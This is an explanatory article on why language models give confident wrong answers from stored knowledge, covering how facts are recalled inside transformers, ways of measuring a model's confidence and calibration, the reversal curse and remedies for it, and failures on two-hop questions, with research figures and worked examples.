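# Why language models give confident wrong answers about facts they have stored

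## What happens when a language model answers a factual question from memory?

A language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build their replies by choosing one piece after another. When such a model answers a factual question without searching the web or reading a document, the answer has to come from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Recall means producing a fact this way.

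Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on how the question is structured. For example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of the actor Tom Cruise. A direct question, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", follows the order in which the training text gave this fact. A reverse question, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", reverses that order. A two-hop question, such as "Who is the mother of the actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun*?", combines the fact with a second one. Cruise is then the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but isn't named in the question.

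Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, put the first two questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It named the mother but not the son. They call this kind of failure the reversal curse, meaning that training on "A is B" does not by itself enable a model to answer with A when given B. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory when they could not write out intermediate steps, although they had stored each of the individual facts. A model can therefore answer the direct question but not the other two.

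### What training puts into the weights

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. The network reads a run of tokens and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training compares this output with the token that really came next, then nudges the weights so that the real token would have been a little more probable. Over the whole body of text, the procedure minimises the sum of

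$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. After a pass over "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the token "Mary" becomes slightly more probable as a continuation of "Tom Cruise's mother is".

This formula has no term for whether the text is true. A model that has completed only this stage, called a base model, approximates the distribution of its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that fitting a model to that distribution produces some errors even when the text contains none. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in a second stage, post-training, where they often also try to reduce such errors.

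The trained network stores a fact as an association in its weights, not as an entry that reads "Cruise, mother, Pfeiffer". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example in which one neuron becomes active when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge and another stands for "in San Francisco". One large weight between them is enough to store the fact, because activity in the first neuron then drives activity in the second. Real networks represent far more features than they have neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains that their associations therefore link directions in activation space, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

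A model may also use different weights to recall the same fact, depending on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for small sets of network components that mattered for one fact in one format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice item. In one seven-billion-parameter model, tested on the official languages of countries, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. They also followed a model through its training and found that, in 48% of the cases they could test, a fact the model already produced in one format failed to appear in another by the time expected if both formats drew on a shared store.

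"The model has the fact" is ambiguous, so it is safer to define an encoded fact by behaviour, as one that the model can reproduce in at least one context, usually one close to the training text. This definition allows for the pattern in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), where models recall facts when the query resembles the training conditions, and recall becomes harder as the query departs from them.

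### From the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the question through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds two updates to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The update $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The update $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately.

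The standard account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It uses about 1,200 prompts for each model.

Recall begins at the subject's last token ("Music"), where the early and middle layers add general information about the subject to the vector, most of it irrelevant to the question. Translated back into words, the vector for "Iron Man" gave Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark, among others. In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the fifty top-scoring tokens for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. Early MLP layers added most of this information. Cancelling their updates in GPT-2 reduced the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while cancelling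 attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile the relation ("is owned by") reaches the prompt's last token, where the network makes its prediction. In the upper layers, attention at that position then reads the enriched subject and extracts the attribute the relation calls for. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking connections. Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while cutting it off from the relation at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. In the last step, attention does more than copy, since the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the candidates in the subject's vector before attention lifted it to first place.

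This extraction appeared in 68% of GPT-2's prompts, so the account is incomplete even for the model it fits best. The study also included only prompts that the models completed correctly, so it describes successful recall and does not show which step fails when an answer is wrong.

Newer models follow the outline but differ in the details. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models. GPT models and most Llama models relied on early MLP layers, as expected, but models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied heavily on early attention layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how few layers are needed to retrieve a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let chosen layers process Merkel's name,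 fed the other layers the vectors for Bill Gates, and checked whether the answer was still "German".

A fact does not seem to be stored in a single place. Recalling one required on average about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. In over 80% of cases a second, longer route through the layers also worked, though nobody yet knows whether the models use such routes in normal operation.

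Whatever the earlier layers compute, the final layer turns the last token's vector into probabilities that sum to one, and some token always has the highest. If the earlier steps never retrieved "Pfeiffer", another name may be the most probable instead. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, which the model produces only when its probability is high enough.

### Errors that carry no warning

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

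Each of those dates is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. The instruction left room for abstention, or declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An unflagged error is a wrong answer given without abstention, hedging or low stated confidence, so the reader has no cue to check it. "Possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" would have been just as wrong, but the hedge would have flagged the error.

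Research on hallucination often fails to separate confident errors from hedged ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so. If researchers compare models by counting every wrong answer alike, a model that learns to hedge its wrong answers scores no better, although its users are better off.

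### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Each of DeepSeek's three dates looks certain on its own, but they contradict one another. A model's apparent confidence depends on how researchers measure it, and they commonly do so in four ways.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer. The network computes a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If a name consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has probability 0.68. Longer answers get smaller products because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the log-probabilities instead. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", also split the probability between them, so a low probability may reflect only the choice of wording.

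Agreement among repeated samples avoids part of this. One asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and sees whether the answers match. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the idea in three steps. They sample a set of answers (ten in their main tests), group together the answers that logically imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups:

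$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$. If a company does not release token probabilities, the share of samples in group $c$ can serve as an estimate of $P(c)$. For ten samples, the entropy is 0 if all have the same meaning, 0.50 if they split eight to two between two meanings, and 2.30 if each has a different meaning.

The third reading, stated confidence, is a number such as "90%" that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. This method works with any chatbot. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the number may reflect learned rhetoric more than internal uncertainty.

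The last reading is the model's own evaluation of a finished answer, which *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls P(True). A second prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options (A) true and (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "A". For short answers, the score was more reliable when the prompt also listed several other answers sampled from the model, presumably because the model could then compare them.

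These readings can disagree because each measures something different. If the training text repeated a popular misconception, every sample will repeat it too, and the semantic entropy will be near zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover consistent errors of this kind. Samples can also scatter over many answers while the model states 95% confidence in each, because the stated number follows the usual tone of an answer.

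Meyer and colleagues compared three of the readings on 99 trivia questions. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer. The same happened for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These rates are rough because each model made so few errors, but the six cases show that agreement between samples doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence score, the scores for 4 to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

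### Calibration and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

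Suppose three models give identical answers to ten questions and differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Right answers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 99% | 60% |
| Questions 6–10 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | | 0 points | 37 points | 0 points |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Model B ranks the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC, but it overstates its accuracy by 19 percentage points on the first five questions and by 55 on the rest. All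 four of its wrong answers have at least 95% confidence, which makes them unflagged errors. Model C is right six times in ten and always states 60%, so it is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

Rescaling can repair a model like B. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, gave probabilities that looked badly calibrated, but flattening them all by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. Rescaling can't help C because its scores contain no ranking to recover. Real methods fall between B and C. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for P(True) across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

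Both numbers also depend on which questions the test contains. Suppose questions 1 to 5 in the table are direct and questions 6 to 10 are reverse. Model C's confidence still matches its overall accuracy exactly, but it is 20 points too low on the direct questions and 20 points too high on the reverse ones.

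## Why does learning "A is B" not teach a model "B is A"?

GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother when asked who she was, but did not name Cruise when asked who her son was. That alone does not show that word order was the cause, because outsiders don't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data.

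### Facts about invented people

They had GPT-4 make up celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models, which means they trained the finished models further, on short documents stating these facts. The name always came before the description for 30 people, and after it for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. Thirty more people appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

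The largest model, with 175 billion weights, answered new questions about the one-order people as follows.

| Order in the training text | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because descriptions are harder to match word for word than names.

A model with zero accuracy could still have learned a weak link from the description to the name, which would make the right name more probable without making it the most probable. So the researchers gave the models a description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set. They did this for four model sizes, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the right name was slightly less probable than the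 random one.

"The Reversal Curse" reports that nothing else helped, including different training settings, a dataset enlarged from 3,000 to 40,000 documents, and a switch to a Llama model. Replacing the facts with instructions didn't help either. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, but accuracy was below 7% when the training text put the answer before the question.

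The failure is limited to facts stored in the weights. GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", but training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model the reverse.

### Celebrities and their parents

The evidence on real facts is weaker. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. GPT-4 named the child only 33% of the time when asked about the parents in those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already identified the parent, so the two percentages have different bases.

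OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could lower its score when it is given a parent and asked to name the child. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The well-known Tom Cruise example is weaker evidence than the average result. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, they noted that GPT-4 sometimes named Cruise as his mother's son if the prompt changed. One of them later agreed that the example was not well chosen, after a reader pointed out that sources use different names for his mother.

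The 33% score is also far above the score of zero for invented people, probably because some of these facts appear on the web in both orders.

### Tracing answers back to training text

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the same effect using influence functions, which estimate how much adding a particular passage to the training text would change the probability of an answer. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington.

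The researchers then wrote passages about an invented country, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much each passage influenced the model to complete a sentence with his name. Reworded passages had a strong influence as long as the name came last, but a much weaker one when it came first. Deleting everything in that sentence except the name made no further difference, so the small remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the statement that he was president.

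The same pattern appeared in translation. For a prompt asking a 52-billion-parameter model to translate English into Mandarin, one passage with English sentences before their translations had an influence of 0.116. When the Mandarin came first, the passage's influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

These results suggest that the effect also arises in ordinary pre-training, not just in fine-tuning on a few invented facts. But influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around a model's final weights, so a model could still learn to reverse facts through a longer process that the method does not capture.

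### Is the reverse always true?

Some readers doubted that the models had made a mistake. Commenting on the post by Berglund and colleagues, Dweomite pointed out that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". Another commenter, Portia, noted that "A is B" often means that A is one of many Bs, and that people use background knowledge to tell which sentences they can reverse. A model that reversed every "is" would therefore often be wrong.

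That is true, but it doesn't explain the result. Each description in the experiment fitted only one person, and the models had 30 other people as examples of facts that work both ways. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, replied that the right name had not become any more probable. If reversal is valid only some of the time, one would still expect a small increase. Another author added that even a one-way relation connects the two names, so "A mothered B" makes sentences such as "B knows A" more likely.

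The objection does rule out a remedy that simply makes every association symmetric. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that such a training method would teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite studies of this effect in human memory, but they know of no case in which people learn something in one direction and cannot recall it at all in the other.

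### The effect in a one-layer model

A very small model is enough to produce the reversal curse. Suppose it reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a vector $e$, and the score for token $b$ following token $a$ is

$$s(b \mid a) = e_b^\top W e_a$$

where $W$ is a square matrix, the only thing that training changes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Zhu and colleagues analyse essentially this model as a simplified one-layer transformer.

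In the simplest case each vector is one-hot, meaning that $e_a$ has a 1 in the place reserved for token $a$ and zeros everywhere else. The score $s(b \mid a)$ is then a single number, the entry $W_{ba}$ in row $b$ and column $a$. Training on "a, then b" lowers the loss $L = -\log p(b \mid a)$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - e_b)\, e_a^\top$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to each token after $a$. Because $e_a$ is zero in every place but one, the gradient is zero outside column $a$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore makes these changes:

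$$\Delta W_{ba} = \eta\,(1 - p_b), \qquad \Delta W_{ca} = -\eta\, p_c \;\;(c \neq b), \qquad \Delta W_{ab} = 0$$

A training step on "A is B" raises the A-to-B entry, $W_{ba}$. The reverse question depends on the B-to-A entry, $W_{ab}$, which is in column $b$, so the step doesn't change it.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens: Cruise, Pfeiffer, Michelle and Syracuse. All scores start at zero, so every token has a probability of 0.25. After one step on "Cruise, then Pfeiffer" with a learning rate of 1, the scores are:

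| Next token | Score after "Cruise" | Score after "Pfeiffer" |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.25 | 0 |
| Pfeiffer | +0.75 | 0 |
| Michelle | −0.25 | 0 |
| Syracuse | −0.25 | 0 |

The probability of "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" is now 0.48. It reaches 0.65 after two steps and 0.92 after ten. The probability of "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer" stays at 0.25, the same as random guessing.

In practice, training on other text would fill the second column. Suppose the model also takes ten steps on "Pfeiffer, then Michelle", as in an alphabetical list of actors. After "Pfeiffer" it then gives "Michelle" a probability of 0.92 and "Cruise" less than 0.03. The link from Cruise to Pfeiffer is as strong as before, but the model confidently gives a different answer to the reverse question.

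Real token vectors overlap a little, unlike one-hot vectors, so an update that raises the forward score also raises the reverse score. The reverse increase is small because it depends on the square of the overlap. If the vectors for A and B have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1, and the vocabulary is large, an early training step raises the reverse score by only about a hundredth as much as the forward score.

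Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, such as "A parent-of B". The training set contains many pairs in both directions, so the model could in principle learn that the two relations are inverses. The probability it assigns to the correct final token approaches 1 for sentences in the training set, but when a pair appears there in only one direction, the probability for the reverse sentence never rises above $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size.

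The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including weights that start at zero, so the researchers also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. On the 60 missing directions, the model did no better than a uniform random guess. When the researchers read out its scores for each pair of tokens, the scores for the missing directions were close to zero.

In the LessWrong discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared recall in larger networks to a one-way look-up table. Attention first brings "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", then a neuron that responds to the two together becomes active, and its output makes "Mary" more likely. Recalling the son from the mother would take a different neuron that responds to her name. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network's depth further separates the two directions. The network represents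 names it has read in its lower layers and names it is about to write in its upper layers, and these layers do not share weights. An update to how the network produces "Pfeiffer" as an output therefore does not directly change how it represents "Pfeiffer" as an input.

### Three explanations

The derivation blames the weight update. Other researchers put the cause earlier, in the training objective or in the text.

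Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to left-to-right prediction. The probability of two tokens appearing together can be split in two ways:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\, p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

The two products are equal in probability theory, but a language model trains only on the left one, and nothing in the objective makes its estimate of $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ correct. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also attributes the failure partly to the objective. Kitouni and colleagues add that the consequences go beyond pairs of names. A model trained on a database of footballers that always puts the name first may memorise every entry and still invent players when asked for those of a certain nationality.

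*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also considers left-to-right training a likely contributor, but stresses that a few facts appear very often in the training text and most appear rarely. A fact that appears only once appears in only one order. Even famous song lyrics appear in one order, because people always write them forwards. GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US anthem, but it gave the wrong line when asked which one comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave".

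These explanations are compatible up to a point. One-sided text explains which facts models fail to reverse, and the objective or the weight update explains why training on one order doesn't teach the other. But they suggest different remedies, and researchers have since tried all three. If the only problem is that the text lacks one order, adding it should be enough. If the problem is the objective, a different objective should work on the same one-sided text. And if the problem is an entry in the weights that never receives an update, anything that updates it should help, even with ordinary left-to-right training and no reversed sentences.

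### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once reversed. The results depended heavily on how they reversed the text. Reversing "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" word by word gives "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise", which also scrambles the mother's name. Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact and gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". A third method cuts the text into random segments of up to $k$ tokens and reverses only the order of the segments.

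They compared these methods on artificial facts that link two made-up names. The table gives the accuracy on reverse questions by length of name.

| Training text | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus random segments, up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Plus entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

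A model that has only seen "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" cannot easily write "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so the reversed text has to contain the answer in the form the model will later produce.

They also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on invented people like those Berglund and colleagues used, with random segments of up to 25 tokens. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 99% when the model had to produce the name from the description, and from 4% to 70% when it had to produce the longer description from the name.

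The gains are narrower on biographies. Models trained on reversed text that kept names whole could give an invented person's full name 99% of the time from all six details in the biography, but about 0% of the time from the birth date alone. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after all the details, so the models learned to produce it from the details together.

Golovneva and colleagues also pre-trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on real text. They trained one on a trillion tokens in both directions and another on two trillion tokens forwards only. Most of the reversed text had its words in reverse order, and 5% of it kept names intact. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, the first model named the celebrity child 10.4% of the time and the second 3.9%. The first model averaged lower on standard benchmarks, 47.6% against 49.4%, because it was trained on half as much distinct text.

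Training on reversed text works, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because it supplies the missing order and trains the missing entry at the same time. Nanda argued on LessWrong that it sidesteps the interesting question of why a model doesn't generalise from one order to the other.

### Filling in blanks

A masked objective hides some tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. When "Cruise" is hidden and "Pfeiffer" is visible, this training updates the B-to-A entry, which left-to-right training never changes.

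Kitouni and colleagues tested this reversal problem with artificial pairs of two-token names. Models trained left to right answered 100% of direct questions correctly and 0% of reverse ones. Training them to fill in a fixed share of hidden tokens gave about 20% accuracy on both. A fixed share often hides only part of a long name, so the model can predict that part from the rest. When the share was redrawn between 0 and 100% each time, accuracy was 100% in both directions. Models trained this way also produced the correct full name from a birth date in 68% of cases, on a smaller set of 10,000 invented people.

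It also passed the test that the objection about "is" calls for. The researchers trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what B leads to and what leads to B. A model that treats every relation as symmetric would confuse A with C. The model with the varying share made no such errors, while a model trained with one version of entity reversal, without markers around the reversed text, made them 44% of the time.

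Results on real text were much weaker. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a small model trained with the varying share scored 7.9% on reverse questions, against 4.3% for left-to-right training, but it did worse on direct questions (11% against 14%). Predicting any part of a text from any other part is a harder task, and accuracy on reverse questions kept rising long after accuracy on direct questions had reached 100%.

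Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks over several rounds, use a similar objective. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that the objective cannot fully explain why these models are less prone to the reversal curse. Restoring A in "A is B" trains the model to find A to the left of B. The reverse question needs A to the right of B, an arrangement the model never saw in training.

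In their one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is

$$\alpha \, Y_{A,B}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention that the blank pays to B, and $Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of the B-to-A association. Position affects $\alpha$ but not $Y_{A,B}$, so an association learned in one arrangement is available in the other.

They tested this by changing only how the model represents position. After training in one order, a model that adds position to the token vectors scored 11.5% on reverse questions with ten-token sequences. The score was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that applies position only when computing attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, a simpler method of the same kind. A left-to-right model scored 0%. The training objective produces the update, and the architecture determines how much that update helps with the reverse order. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, fine-tuning in one order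 also raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, though that probability stayed below the direct answer's.

### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added training sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They kept left-to-right training and added no sentences in which B comes before A.

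It seems odd that such empty sentences could help, given that the update in the one-layer model never touches the B-to-A entry. But in a transformer, $W$ is a product of two matrices. Each token in effect has one vector $r$ for when the model reads it and another, $o$, for when the model predicts it:

$$s(b \mid a) = o_b \cdot r_a$$

Training on "A, then B" pulls $r_a$ and $o_b$ together. "A, then A" pulls $r_a$ towards $o_a$, and "B, then B" pulls $r_b$ towards $o_b$. All four vectors end up pointing in similar directions, so the reverse score, $o_a \cdot r_b$, also rises.

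Ma and colleagues prove a version of this using the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which gradient descent tends to keep small in this model. A simplified case shows the idea. Let the columns stand for reading A and B, the rows for predicting A and B, and $t$ for the reverse entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm is 2.24 if $t = 0$ and 2 if $t = 1$, so the solution with the smallest norm includes the reverse fact. Without the identity sentences, the two diagonal entries can be zero, and the smallest solution has $t = 0$. The proof also assumes that the model already represents "wife of" as the opposite of "husband of".

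The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Training on "The husband of Alice is Bob" alone gave 0% accuracy on reverse questions, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy reached about 50% when they trained on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob", and six copies of the original fact. Many of the errors came from a shortcut in which the model copied the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

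This result counts against the view that a left-to-right model must see B before A. It is less clear that the model worked out the reverse by itself, because "Alice's husband" describes Bob, so the added sentence states the reverse fact without his name. The method is also fragile. Accuracy was near 100% for one-token names but 10% for three-token names, and it fell to 12% under a different setting for weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

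### One fact, two entries

A model that answers in both directions might have a single representation of the fact, or it might have learned each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which was true of two models that could answer in both directions because they were trained to fill in masked (hidden) words. One was BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. The other was Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model that they fine-tuned on passages with blanks, each followed by the complete passage.

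The researchers first repeated the training without ever hiding A, the item that a reverse question asks for. Accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities fell from 86.4% to 0% for BERT and from 45.0% to 0% for Gemma. Training the models to predict other parts of the sentence did not enable them to answer reverse questions. The identity bridge is consistent with this finding, because the sentences it adds also make the model predict A.

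They then compared the models' internal activity when answering a direct question and its reverse. If both answers drew on one representation, the two patterns should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the change in activity from a fact to its reverse from the change to some other fact. In Gemma, it could not distinguish the reverse from an unrelated fact, and in BERT, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. So they found no general operation for reversing facts, although a linear classifier would miss a more complicated one.

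This agrees with the shared association that Jeon and colleagues describe. Their model uses the same B-to-A entry for two word orders, but its A-to-B entry is still separate.

If the two directions are separate entries, then fixing the reversal curse means teaching the model more facts, and the training needed grows with the number of facts. A model can also hold one direction correctly and the other wrongly, and correcting one may not correct the other. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits to a model's stored facts took effect in only one direction. A high score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model answers reverse ones, at least when it has to produce the answer itself rather than pick it from a list. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest designing objectives or architectures that tie the two entries together, so that learning one direction would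 also update the other.

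## Why does a model that knows two facts fail to combine them?

The reversal curse arises when a question reverses the order of the training text, but models also struggle with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, even when both facts follow that order. A small model may know that Hamlet comes from Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, yet answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes this as a typical error of three models with one to two billion parameters. On 20 pairs of linked facts, the models together answered 119 of 120 single-fact questions correctly, but only 35 of 60 two-hop questions.

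A person can work in steps, first Denmark and then Copenhagen. A model that has to answer at once can do so only by latent reasoning, which means combining facts inside the network's layers without writing out any intermediate steps. (If it writes "Denmark" first, only an ordinary single-fact question remains.)

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) gave this failure a name and a measure when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both single facts right:

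$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both facts right}}$$

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions chain two to four facts. For 1,029 of the two-hop questions, which chain two facts, the model answered both single-fact questions correctly. It still got 420 of those two-hop questions wrong, or 41%.

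The model also missed 301 two-hop questions for which it got at least one of the single facts wrong. Including them would raise the figure to 54%, but the gap leaves them out because an unknown fact, rather than a failure to combine facts, could explain the error. The same calculation gives 56% for GPT-J, an older model, and 59% for Llama 3 8B when the questions chain three or four facts.

Press and colleagues found that the gap persisted in GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters. In later model families it shrinks with size, though slowly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). The gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest one. These figures are averages over four tasks,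 of which only two are about facts, while the others are arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. For a three-billion-parameter model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task.

Longer chains are much harder. *ImplicitHop* tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode switched off. On questions that required combining four or more known facts from memory, no model got more than 12% right.

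### Right answers that need no combining

Tests can underestimate how often a model fails to combine facts, because it can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining anything. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity connecting the two facts is John Lennon. A model that associates the song title directly with Yoko Ono would answer correctly without representing Lennon.

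To exclude questions that a model could answer without combining two facts, the researchers gave each model two incomplete versions of each of the 82,020 questions. For "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", one version left out the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and the other left out the first relation ("The spouse of *Imagine* is"). They dropped the question if the model answered either version correctly. This removed about 13% of the questions for Llama 3 8B.

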